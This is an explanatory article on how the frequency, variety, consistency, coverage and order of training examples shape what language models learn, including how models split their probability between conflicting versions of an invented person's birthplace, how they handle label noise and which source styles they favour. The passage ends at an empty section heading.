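# How training examples shape what a model generalises, and when conflicting or sparse examples leave meanings unstable

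## What are exposure history and stable meaning in a trained model?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until those probabilities fit a very large collection of documents. The model's exposure history is everything it trained on, described by how often each item appeared, in how many forms, how consistently and in what order. A learned meaning is stable when the model's answer stays the same across different wordings of the question, different irrelevant text around it, and near-identical training runs. The capital of France is probably stable in this sense, but a fact that appears rarely in the documents, or in conflicting versions, may not be.

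### From text to parameters

Training of this kind needs no hand-made labels, because the next word of the text is itself the correct answer, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The model takes in a passage, puts a probability on each token (a word or a piece of one) that might follow, and incurs a penalty. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that did follow:

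loss = −log p(token that came next)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, so a confident mistake is expensive.

The numbers that turn a passage into probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights. Small experimental models have tens of millions of them and commercial models many billions. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter, and then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

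new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. A training run is a long series of these steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in the run. The random seed is the number that determines the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents.

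The update rule is the same for true and false sentences. Training on a sentence that says a person was born in one city raises the probability of that city after similar words, and training on a sentence that names a different city lowers it.

Developers first pretrain a model by running this procedure on an enormous general corpus, much of it from the web. They may then fine-tune it by continuing on a smaller, more specific set of documents. The simplest form of fine-tuning uses the same loss and the same updates, and Jurafsky and Martin treat it as though the new data came at the end of the pretraining data. Fine-tuning is therefore the last part of the model's exposure history.

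All of this is in-weights learning, in which the association is stored in the model's parameters. Researchers call the result parametric knowledge. A model can also pick up an association from the text in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt includes a paragraph that says where a stranger was born, the model can use it to answer a question about the stranger's birthplace. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect of the added text in a transformer block, the repeating unit of most current language models, is mathematically equivalent to a small temporary edit of some of the weights. The stored weights don't change, so the model loses the association once the text is removed.

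A correct answer could come from the context or the weights, so experimenters need tests that rule out one of them. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models to label handwritten characters. To test in-context learning, they used characters that had never appeared in training and reassigned the labels at random for each test sequence, so the model could get the answer only from the sequence. To test in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a familiar character after a context that did not include that character, so the model had to rely on its weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests, built from rare and common tokens.

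### What counts as a meaning

"Meaning" here is the pattern of answers and inferences that a model produces for an item, together with the representation behind that pattern. Measuring the stability of meaning in this sense does not require settling the old dispute about whether a system trained on text understands any of it. A representation is the long list of numbers, called activations, that the model computes internally for a piece of text. Researchers read representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover some property from the activations. If a probe can recover a person's birthplace from the activations at that person's name, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the model may not use it.

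The running example is an invented person, Edda Varley. Some training documents give her birthplace as city A, and others give it as city B. The model's meaning for "Varley's birthplace" includes how it completes "Edda Varley was born in", how it answers a direct question, what it infers about the country she grew up in, and what a probe recovers from the activations at her name.

A model can have some of these parts without the others, even when all the documents agree. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a model may complete a sentence from a biography word for word and still fail to answer a question about the same fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *How do language models learn facts?*, where memorisation stays tied to particular training sentences and knowledge is information that the model can use apart from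 the form in which it first appeared. A test of meaning therefore has to include wordings that are absent from the training data.

### Five properties of exposure history

Varley's documents could differ in any of the following ways.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How many times the fact appears | Forty documents mention Varley's birthplace, or only two |
| Variety | How many wordings and settings it appears in | "Was born in", "is a native of" and "grew up in", or one sentence copied forty times |
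| Consistency | How far the documents agree | Thirty have city A and ten have city B |
| Coverage | How much of the range of cases a rule applies to is in the data | The data include questions and answers about the birthplaces of half the people, but not about Varley's |
| Order | When in training each document comes | All the city A documents come in pretraining, all the city B documents in fine-tuning |

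Frequency and variety are easy to confuse because a fact that appears often on the open web usually appears in many forms. Synthetic data can vary them separately. Part 3.3 of Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) defines exposures as the number of times a piece of knowledge appears in training. In one of its datasets, the sentences are newly sampled for each exposure, so a thousand exposures to a person will rarely include the same biography twice. Another dataset has one fixed biography per person, so it has far less variety even when the number of exposures is the same.

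Exposure history strongly affects whether a model can use what it was trained on. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. The models scored 9.7% when each person had one biography and over 96.6% when each had five, with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Timing mattered almost as much. With one biography per person, mixing the questions into training from the start, instead of saving them for the end, raised the score on the other half to 86.6%. No document in these experiments contradicted another, so a model can fail to give a usable answer without any conflict in its data. Anyone who blames an unstable answer on contradiction first has to rule out thin or badly timed exposure.

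### Three forms of fluid meaning

"Fluid" is a loose word for a meaning that does not stay put, and it covers three conditions that call for different tests.

A split meaning is one where the model divides its probability between two or more answers to the same question. After "Edda Varley was born in", the model might put 0.6 on city A and 0.4 on city B, and it might do so in every training run and for every wording. The test for a split is to read the answer probabilities directly, because generated text can be misleading. If the user's settings always pick the most likely token, the output is city A every time, which hides the split. If the settings sample at random from the distribution, the answer varies between tries, which looks like instability even though the probabilities are unchanged.

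Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, built a case very close to Varley's. They continued the training of four existing models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, either a university or an employer. They also trained a comparison model on the same people without the contradictory versions. They measured entropy, which is 0 when a single answer has all the probability and rises as others take a share. It fell towards 0 by the final layer in the comparison model, but rose towards 1 in the model trained with contradictions. A model that had learned nothing and spread probability over every university on the list would also have high entropy, so a finding of split meaning also requires checking that the probability is on the two answers from the documents.

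A context-dependent meaning changes predictably with a cue in the text. A cue is a feature, such as style or source, that predicts which of the conflicting answers will follow. If every document that gives city A is a newspaper article and every document that gives city B is an encyclopaedia entry, a model might answer city A after a prompt in newspaper style and city B after one in encyclopaedic style, with high confidence both times. This can be tested by changing only the cue and checking whether the answer changes with it. Ordinary words with several senses also vary in meaning from document to document, and this is not considered a defect.

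A meaning is unstable if the model's answer changes when nothing relevant has changed, which can be tested by comparing answers across seeds, checkpoints or rewordings of the same question. For example, two models trained on the same documents with different seeds might disagree about whether Edda Varley was born in city A or city B. The answer might also change between neighbouring checkpoints, or between "Where was Edda Varley born?" and "What is Edda Varley's birthplace?"

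Few experiments make that comparison for individual facts. Pham and colleagues ran each experiment once, reasoning that their measurements involved no randomness. One run is enough to measure the split in a given model, but it doesn't show whether a second training run would have favoured the same university. Averaging over seeds, as Zucchet and colleagues do with five, shows that an overall learning curve is reproducible, but it can hide changes in individual facts. If the model's answer changes from city A to city B for fifty people between two runs, and from B to A for another fifty, the average stays the same.

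The forms also overlap. A model that gives city A a probability of 0.51 and city B a probability of 0.49 has a split meaning, but a small disturbance can reverse its top answer, so anyone who recorded only top answers would call the meaning unsettled. Comparing the probabilities avoids this mistake.

It is harder to tell an irrelevant rewording from a cue. Pham and colleagues describe conflicts that create unstable internal representations, where different prompts bring out different facts. By the definitions above, this fits an unsettled meaning and a context-dependent one equally well. If the encyclopaedias happened to use "birthplace" and the newspapers "born", then swapping the words is a relevant change, and a model that switches cities has learned a real regularity. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what was in the documents.

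A stable meaning can be wrong. A model that answers city B in every run and for every wording of the question has a stable meaning, even if Varley's inventor had city A in mind.

### Why researchers invent people and languages

For most large models, nobody outside the company knows what the training documents contained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Union has a similar rule. The early summaries are vague, as Orr (2026) describes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled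 and user data, which is too general to show how many documents mention a given person, let alone how many disagree.

Most models that anyone can download are no better in this respect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with its data recipe, although a Swiss public consortium released its data with its model. Even with a fully public corpus, it would be hard to count how often a fact appears. Allen-Zhu and Li note that filtering out one question about Lincoln's birthplace does not remove versions of it in French or in bad grammar, or a version that asks where Lincoln grew up.

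Synthetic biographies avoid this problem. The researcher invents people, randomly assigns each a birthplace, university, employer and so on, and uses templates to turn these attributes into sentences. The facts are unlikely to have appeared in earlier text because the names are made up. Since the attributes are independent, or nearly so, the model cannot infer a person's birthplace from their university and has to learn the birthplace itself. The researcher also sets each of the five properties by hand, and the models are small enough to train repeatedly.

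*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) draws each person's birth city at random from a list of 200. A model that had learned the list but nothing about individuals could do no better on average than give the right city a probability of 1/200, which is a loss of log 200, or about 5.3. Zucchet and colleagues use a baseline of this kind and count only performance above it as knowledge. They also hold back some sentence templates for each person and test on those, so that a model cannot score well by reciting training sentences.

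Artificial grammars serve the same purpose for rules. An artificial grammar is a short set of instructions for producing strings of symbols, such as "some number of a's, then the same number of b's". The researcher knows the rule exactly and can train the model only on strings of up to ten symbols, then test it on a string of twenty. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning it uses cases of a kind the training data did not contain. Such a test is hard to set up with English because nobody can list all the sentences that bear on a rule of English grammar.

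Pham and colleagues warn that conflicts injected by fine-tuning may not resemble the ones that arise naturally in pretraining. When they repeated their work with facts about real people and events, the interventions on a model's internals that had flipped its answers about invented people were markedly less effective. They attribute this partly to the competing answers having already appeared in the pretraining data an unknown number of times.

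## What does a model learn from examples that contradict each other?

Suppose 100 documents give Edda Varley's birthplace, 70 as city A and 30 as city B, and the words before the city are always the same. Because the wording is identical, the model has to use the same probabilities for all 100 documents. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when those probabilities match the proportions in the documents, 0.7 for city A and 0.3 for city B, so successful training produces a model that splits its prediction between the two cities.

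### Why the loss is lowest at the training frequencies

Let p be the probability of city A, and let the model put all the rest on city B. A document that names city A costs −ln p and one that names city B costs −ln(1 − p), so the average loss over the 100 documents is

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). An even split gives a loss of 0.693. Near-certainty about the majority answer, at p = 0.99, raises the average loss to 1.389, more than twice the minimum, because each of the 30 city B documents has a loss of 4.61.

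The same holds for any number of answers. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups the training text by context and writes the loss as a sum of two parts:

average loss = entropy of the training data + KL divergence between the training frequencies and the model's probabilities

The entropy depends only on the documents. The KL divergence measures the mismatch between the frequencies and the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when every probability equals the matching frequency. Training can remove the KL divergence but not the entropy. In Varley's case the entropy is the 0.611, and a longer run or a larger model would not change it.

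This assumes a model flexible enough to match the frequencies in every context at once. Thrampoulidis found the exact conditions for linear models, in which the representation of each context stays fixed and only the last layer trains. Under those conditions, gradient descent reaches logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) whose difference equals the log of the frequency ratio. For Varley, that is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Language models also train their representations, so the theorem is only a guide to what they do.

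### Pushes that never die out

Gradient descent reaches this balance through many small corrections. Let z be the logit of city A minus the logit of city B, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Differentiating the loss on a single document with respect to z gives

gradient = prediction − target

The model assigns probability p to city A, and the target is 1 for a document that names city A and 0 for one that names city B. Each gradient descent update changes the logit z by the target minus p, times the learning rate. At p = 0.7, a city A document raises z by 0.3 (times the learning rate) and a city B document lowers it by 0.7. Over 70 city A documents and 30 city B documents, these changes cancel, because 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7 both equal 21.

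With a full vocabulary, the same formula applies to the logit of every token. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the loss has no explicit penalty for tokens that did not appear. Their probabilities fall because the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1. Training on a document that names city B therefore lowers the probability of city A, even if the document never mentions city A.

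If all 100 documents named city A, each push would be 1 − p. It would shrink to 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, after which further training would barely change p. With conflicting documents, the pushes stay near 0.3 for city A documents and 0.7 for city B documents, however long training continues. They cancel over the whole set, but each update uses only one batch, and a batch rarely has exactly seven city A documents for every three city B documents, so most updates still shift p.

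In a batch of ten documents with five of each, the average push is 0.2 downwards, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the logit difference z falls by 0.1 and p drops from 0.70 to 0.68. The next batch may push it back up. If z were the only thing that could change, its variance would be roughly the learning rate divided by twice the batch size, and p would typically be about 0.03 away from 0.7. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes these fluctuations smaller. A fluctuation of 0.03 doesn't change the top answer when the documents divide 70 to 30, but it could change it from one checkpoint to the next if they divided 51 to 49.

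A split answer is also more sensitive to other small disturbances. Slightly rewording the question may shift z a little, which changes p by roughly p(1 − p) times that shift. This factor is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small shift in z changes p about twenty times as much at 0.7.

### Do trained models match the frequencies?

Pham and colleagues' experiments on invented people test frequency matching directly. Each contested person had one biography for each version of the disputed fact, so frequency matching predicts equal probabilities. The average probabilities of the two answers were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, 0.40 and 0.40 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.34 and 0.35 in OPT-2.7B, and 0.37 and 0.37 in Qwen3-4B. The remaining probability went to other tokens. This partly reflects imperfect learning, since comparison models trained without contradictions assigned only 0.60 to 0.66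 to their single answer.

Each of the two answers was among the model's top two for 74% to 89% of the prompts, so both were likely answers for most people, and the average near one half was not mainly a mix of people about whom the model was certain in opposite directions. The top answer was much less stable than the averages. Pham and colleagues asked the question in five wordings, and each answer came first at least once for 49% to 69% of the contested people, depending on the model. This is consistent with a nearly even split, where a small shift in probability can change which answer comes first.

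Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions about the real world. They found that base models, which have been through pretraining only, are well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. When such a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right about 70% of the time. They explain that if a model were 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made it.

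Calibration is a weaker property than frequency matching because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy across many questions, not with the number of documents supporting each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant, systematically breaks calibration, as does having the model reason step by step before it answers. A finished assistant's probabilities may therefore be weak evidence of how many pretraining documents supported each answer.

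### A cue that predicts the answer

So far, the words before the city have been the same in every document. Now suppose that 60 of the documents are formal and 40 are informal, and that the split between cities differs between the two groups.

| Documents | Number | City A | City B | Best probability for city A | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 60 | 57 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
| Informal | 40 | 13 | 27 | 0.325 | 0.631 |
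| All, ignoring style | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.611 |

A model that uses the style has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.199 + 0.4 × 0.631, or about 0.371, compared with 0.611 for a model that ignores it. Learning a context-dependent meaning therefore lowers the loss by 0.24 nats per document.

Gradient descent finds the style cue because formal and informal documents push the model in opposite directions. If the model starts by giving city A a probability of 0.7 everywhere, the formal documents push city A's logit up by 57 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = 15, and the informal ones push it down by 27 × 0.7 − 13 × 0.3 = 15. These pushes cancel for any parameter that affects both styles equally, but not for one whose effect depends on the style. Training can move that parameter to raise city A's probability after formal text and lower it after informal text.

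The result mixes two forms of fluid meaning. After a formal opening, the model is nearly sure of city A. After an informal one, it leans towards city B, but the informal documents still disagree, so its answer is even more divided than before. Formal style matters here only because it happens to predict the city; a preference for formal sources as such would be a separate effect. The arithmetic also doesn't determine the answer to a bare question in neither style.

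### Memorising each document

Real documents differ in more than style. If each of the 100 documents has some unique text before the birthplace, such as a headline or a date, the model can memorise which city follows each opening. Its training loss can then approach zero, well below 0.371, the lowest loss it can reach from the cue alone.

Neural networks can memorise labels that follow no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A standard network still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.8% on new ones, about the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only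 some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their errors on new pictures rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can evidently learn a real pattern and memorise exceptions to it in the same training run.

A 2026 re-examination, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, concludes that a simple model class, meaning a small range of patterns that a network can fit, cannot explain why such networks generalise well on true labels. They can fit almost anything, so capacity alone does not determine whether they learn the rule or memorise the examples.

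Memorising an example lowers a model's training loss only if the example repeats. The random labels stayed the same on every pass through the data, and the networks began to fit them only after several passes. When a language model is trained on each document only once, its loss on a document is computed before the update that could store it. Memorising the document therefore doesn't lower the loss, but learning a cue lowers it on later documents. Popular texts repeat on the web, so memorising them can lower the loss.

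If a model had only memorised the 100 documents, the training data would not determine its answer to a plain question about Varley's birthplace, because the question matches none of the documents' openings.

### Random errors and coherent errors

In the examples so far, nothing in the loss makes one city more correct than the other. Some subjects have structure that might favour the correct answer. In mathematics, correct answers all follow from the same rules, so they might be easier to learn than a collection of mistakes. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. The main corpus had 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution.

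The wrong solutions contained either random or coherent errors. With random errors, one solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, and the next might contain an unrelated mistake. With coherent errors, the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

One way to test whether a model prefers correct solutions is to count how often it gives the correct solution to a problem a higher probability than a wrong one. This pairwise test is badly misleading when errors are random. Suppose half the training examples for a problem give the correct answer and the rest are split equally among ten wrong answers. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. It scores 100% on the test because the correct answer is ten times as probable as any one wrong answer, even though the wrong answers together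 are as probable as the correct one.

Krestnikov's current version, from November 2026, instead adds up all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

summed share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + sum of p over all possible wrong solutions]

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models scored 59.0% on the main corpus and 59.4% on a second corpus in which each problem appeared with only one solution, right or wrong. The pairwise test gave 87.4% for the same models on the main corpus, so it overstated the preference several times over.

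Krestnikov notes that the summed share of 59% leaves out every string the generator could not produce, so it is not the model's total probability for the correct answer. A model that put 0.5 on the correct answer, 0.35 on possible errors and 0.15 on other strings would also score 59%. The excess over 50% might come partly from the model not having fully learned which errors are possible. Smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, but this doesn't show a preference for errors, since a model that hasn't learned the arithmetic will also score low. In a calibration test, models of 3.5 million parameters trained on data with no errors scored only 64%, where a perfect score would be 100%.

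When the wrong answers followed a coherent rule, models did not favour the correct ones. Between solutions of equal length, they preferred the correct one in 46.7% to 49.9% of pairs across the two corpora and all four model sizes. Frequency had a large effect. When false solutions made up 60% of the corpus, the smallest models preferred them in 72% of pairs, and when false solutions made up 80%, they did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because a coherent rule gives only one wrong answer per problem.

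Spreading errors across many alternatives also affects what a model writes. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models generate solutions, always taking the most likely next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems and those trained with the coherent rule solved 35.5%. A correct answer can be the most likely one because the wrong answers split the remaining probability.

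A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each wrong answer added an offset to a product in the problem. One corpus used randomly chosen wrong answers. In others, a selector, which was a calculation on digits in the problem, determined which offset to use from a fixed table of ten. The simplest selector was the last digit of one number, so a 3 might always give the same offset. Krestnikov scored the models trained on these corpora against the same set of wrong answers.

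| What determined the wrong answer | Summed share at 474 million parameters | Summed share at 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Two digits | 49.2% | Not run |
| Three digits | 48.8% | Not run |
| All the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The last row is a control. Its errors followed an exact rule, but the models failed to learn it, and the result was the same as with random errors. Errors that follow a rule therefore affect the model differently from random ones only if it can learn the rule well enough to predict them.

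The drop below 50% might reflect a shift towards the false answers or only less confidence in the correct ones, and Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell which. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the one-digit selector picked. The architecture may also matter. With random errors, a GPT-2 design with 413 million parameters scored 51.2%, and a Qwen3 design of nearly the same size scored 56.8%.

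The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, and that this preference grows as the false set becomes more complicated. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this claim. One of the supporting experiments assigned several false rules to problems at random. As the number of rules increased from two to ten, pairwise accuracy rose from 79% to 90%, but the summed share of the correct answers fell from 48% to 39%. Adding rules had created more ways to be wrong, with less probability on each wrong answer. A second experiment, which lengthened the description of a single false system, had the same flaw.

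In that second experiment, however, the correct answers beat the simplest false rule, with a summed share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Some coherent errors may therefore be at a disadvantage, but nobody has yet identified which property determines this.

### What label noise does to a model

Image recognition researchers had studied the effect of wrong labels for years before anyone trained language models on false algebra. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled picture. With 100 copies, about 11 of the 101 labels for each picture were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. Their best network still recognised over 90% of new digits.

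Frequency matching explains how this is possible. The best prediction for such data gives the right digit a probability of 0.109 and each of the other nine 0.099. The noise greatly lowers the model's confidence by making the distribution almost flat, but it has very little effect on the ranking. The right digit still comes first, and accuracy counts only the top answer.

The same reasoning implies that accuracy should fall once some wrong label becomes as common as the right one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by concentrating the noise on particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy held up until the most common false label was about as frequent as the correct one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) covers noise that falls evenly on all the wrong classes. It proves that certain classifiers approach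 the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the proportion of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, and the digit experiment, at about 89%, was just below it. With two classes the limit is 50%. If every document about Varley names one of two cities, all the errors name the same city, and a bare majority of errors is enough to change the top answer.

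Models also need more clean data to tolerate more noise. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (ICLR 2026), Liu and Jin compared several families of models trained on data with random errors. They kept the amount of correct training constant and added wrong examples. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, they replaced target tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary. When half the targets were wrong, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

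Liu and Jin call this a modest increase and a sign of resilience. Frequency matching predicts almost the same figure. If half the targets are random and nothing in the context marks them, the model predicts best by halving the probability it gives each genuine continuation. Halving a probability adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, which would raise it from 2.87 to 3.56. The model seems to have learned both the noise rate and English, the latter nearly as well as before.

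Noise does far less harm when the context signals that it is coming. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, also trained GPT-2 models, but they added stretches of gibberish to the corpus. When gibberish made up 5% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. The tokens before each random token were random as well, so the context showed which kind of text was coming. A model can therefore make vague predictions after gibberish while still making precise ones after English. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that clean text and noise never share a context.

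A model can be harmed even if its loss is low. Ru and colleagues trained another model with gibberish drawn from a small part of the vocabulary, then used its representations for four text-classification tasks. With a simple linear classifier, average accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 71.2% for the model trained on clean text. With a slightly larger classifier, accuracy did not drop, so the damage was small and depended on the classifier.

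The other model families in Liu and Jin's comparison seem at first to respond very differently. With as many wrong labels as right ones, an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95% to 85%. A classifier trained on the full ImageNet collection lost no accuracy, but it also received extra training. For diffusion models, which generate pictures from a class label, the proportion of generated CIFAR-10 pictures that matched the requested class fell from 94% to 41%.

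Liu and Jin attribute the collapse to how little information a class label gives a diffusion model. But much of it may come from how the models are scored. A classifier gets credit when its top answer is right, while a diffusion model is scored on the samples it draws. If half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a generator that matches the training frequencies will produce something else half the time. Its score should then fall to about 47%, which accounts for most of the drop.

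### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones accumulate

Liu and Jin also compared the directions of the gradients from individual training examples at the start of training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52, and pairs of corrupted examples averaged about 0.001. Gradients from clean examples therefore add up to a large total, while those from corrupted examples largely cancel. With half the examples corrupted, the total gradient from clean examples was 3.0 times as large as the total from corrupted ones in batches of four, and 3.8 times as large in batches of eight.

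Batch size matters more as noise increases. The GPT-2 run with equal numbers of correct and incorrect targets failed to converge until Liu and Jin made the batches twelve times as large. Rolnick and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by analysing the loss function. They argued that in an infinitely large batch, uniform label noise shrinks the useful part of the gradient without changing its direction.

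Random errors do not cancel completely, because although they favour no particular wrong answer, they all tend to flatten the probabilities. This is why the right digit could remain the most likely answer with a probability of only 0.109, and why the GPT-2 model's loss rose by almost exactly ln 2.

Systematic errors favour a particular answer. If 30 documents copy the same mistake about Varley's birthplace, all 30 push the model towards city B. Doubling the batch size doubles, on average, the number of examples for both city B and the correct city, so their ratio stays the same. The examples of a false rule also reinforce one another across different problems. Every solution that treats a(b + c) as ab + c pushes the shared parameters in a similar direction, so the model can apply the mistake to expressions that were never in the corpus. Random slips have no such pattern, so the model can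 only learn how common they are or memorise them one by one.

Mistakes in real data probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Liu and Jin tested an intermediate case by using a partly trained model to produce the flawed targets, so that the errors resembled those of a weak system. At a 50% error rate, the loss rose by 31.5% on a translation task and by 17.9% on a summarisation task. They attribute the smaller rise to the longer source texts in summarisation, which give the model more information to counter a bad target. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of source length.

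## Which version of a contested fact wins, and where in the network is it decided?

If two versions of a fact are equally common in the training data and nothing else separates them, a model that matches their frequencies gives each a probability near one half. Real documents also differ in style, spelling and source, while a user's question often has none of these features. The training loss doesn't determine how a model should answer such a question. In experiments, models are more likely to give the version that appeared in formal prose, and further training can remove or reverse this bias.

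### Newspaper style against novel style

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied and employer. They wrote five differently worded biographies for each set, using one style for the first set and another for the second. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the biographies and compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the two versions of each fact. Their preference score is the percentage of pairs in which the version from a given style had the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

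| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The score counts wins and ignores their size, so 63.9% is compatible with a nearly even split for most people.

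When Li and colleagues rewrote the plain test statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time. This suggests that newspapers did not win only because the plain statements resembled newspaper prose. The scores for individual facts changed much more than the average. The preference for the newspaper's birth date fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and the preference for its subject of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%.

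The strength of the preference for newspapers over social media also varies between models. Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, favoured newspapers 77.3% of the time, while two Chinese models tested on Chinese text did so 57.2% and 60.1% of the time. Within the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference.

Formal prose may be easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on one style at a time, with no conflicts, it learned faster and reached higher accuracy on newspapers and scientific reports. One of their novel-style sentences begins "Once upon a time" and describes the city of Paris giving birth to someone destined to make a mark. Most of those words don't connect the person with the date or the city.

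### A preference for what has agreed before

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call the consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. Newspapers and scientific reports usually agree with other documents about the world, and novels often don't. During training, a model could learn which features are common in texts that agree with other documents, and then learn more from new texts that have those features.

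To test it with features the model had not seen in pretraining, they began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. They divided the invented people into an evidence set and a test set. For each person in the evidence set, the training data had one biography from a group A newspaper, a conflicting one from a group B newspaper, and several neutral biographies that supported one of the two versions. Each person in the test set had only the two conflicting biographies, so nothing else in the data about that person favoured either version.

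When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the preference score for the test set stayed near 50%. When more of them supported group A, the model favoured group A's version of facts about the test people too. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference grew over about ten passes through the data and then levelled off. The model also learned a subtler cue when every biography cited the same newspaper and the two groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

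The model's representations of names from the same group moved together when the newspaper's name came at the start of the biography, but did not separate into groups when it came at the end. A language model processes text from left to right, so a newspaper's name at the end comes too late to help it predict the facts.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to the original styles. When the evidence set supported newspapers and novels equally, the preference for newspapers almost disappeared. When it supported novels nine to one, the preference reversed. Ease of learning cannot explain the reversal, since the novel-style sentences were no easier than before. The experiment shows that agreement can create a preference during fine-tuning, but not that it created the newspaper preference during pretraining. Testing that would require pretraining models on altered corpora, which Li and colleagues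 found too expensive.

Training documents can also agree on something false. In Krestnikov's algebra experiments, a false rule did about as well as the correct one when the errors were coherent and equally common. By the same reasoning, a model should come to favour novels if most of its training documents repeated what novels said.

### Learning which sources are reliable

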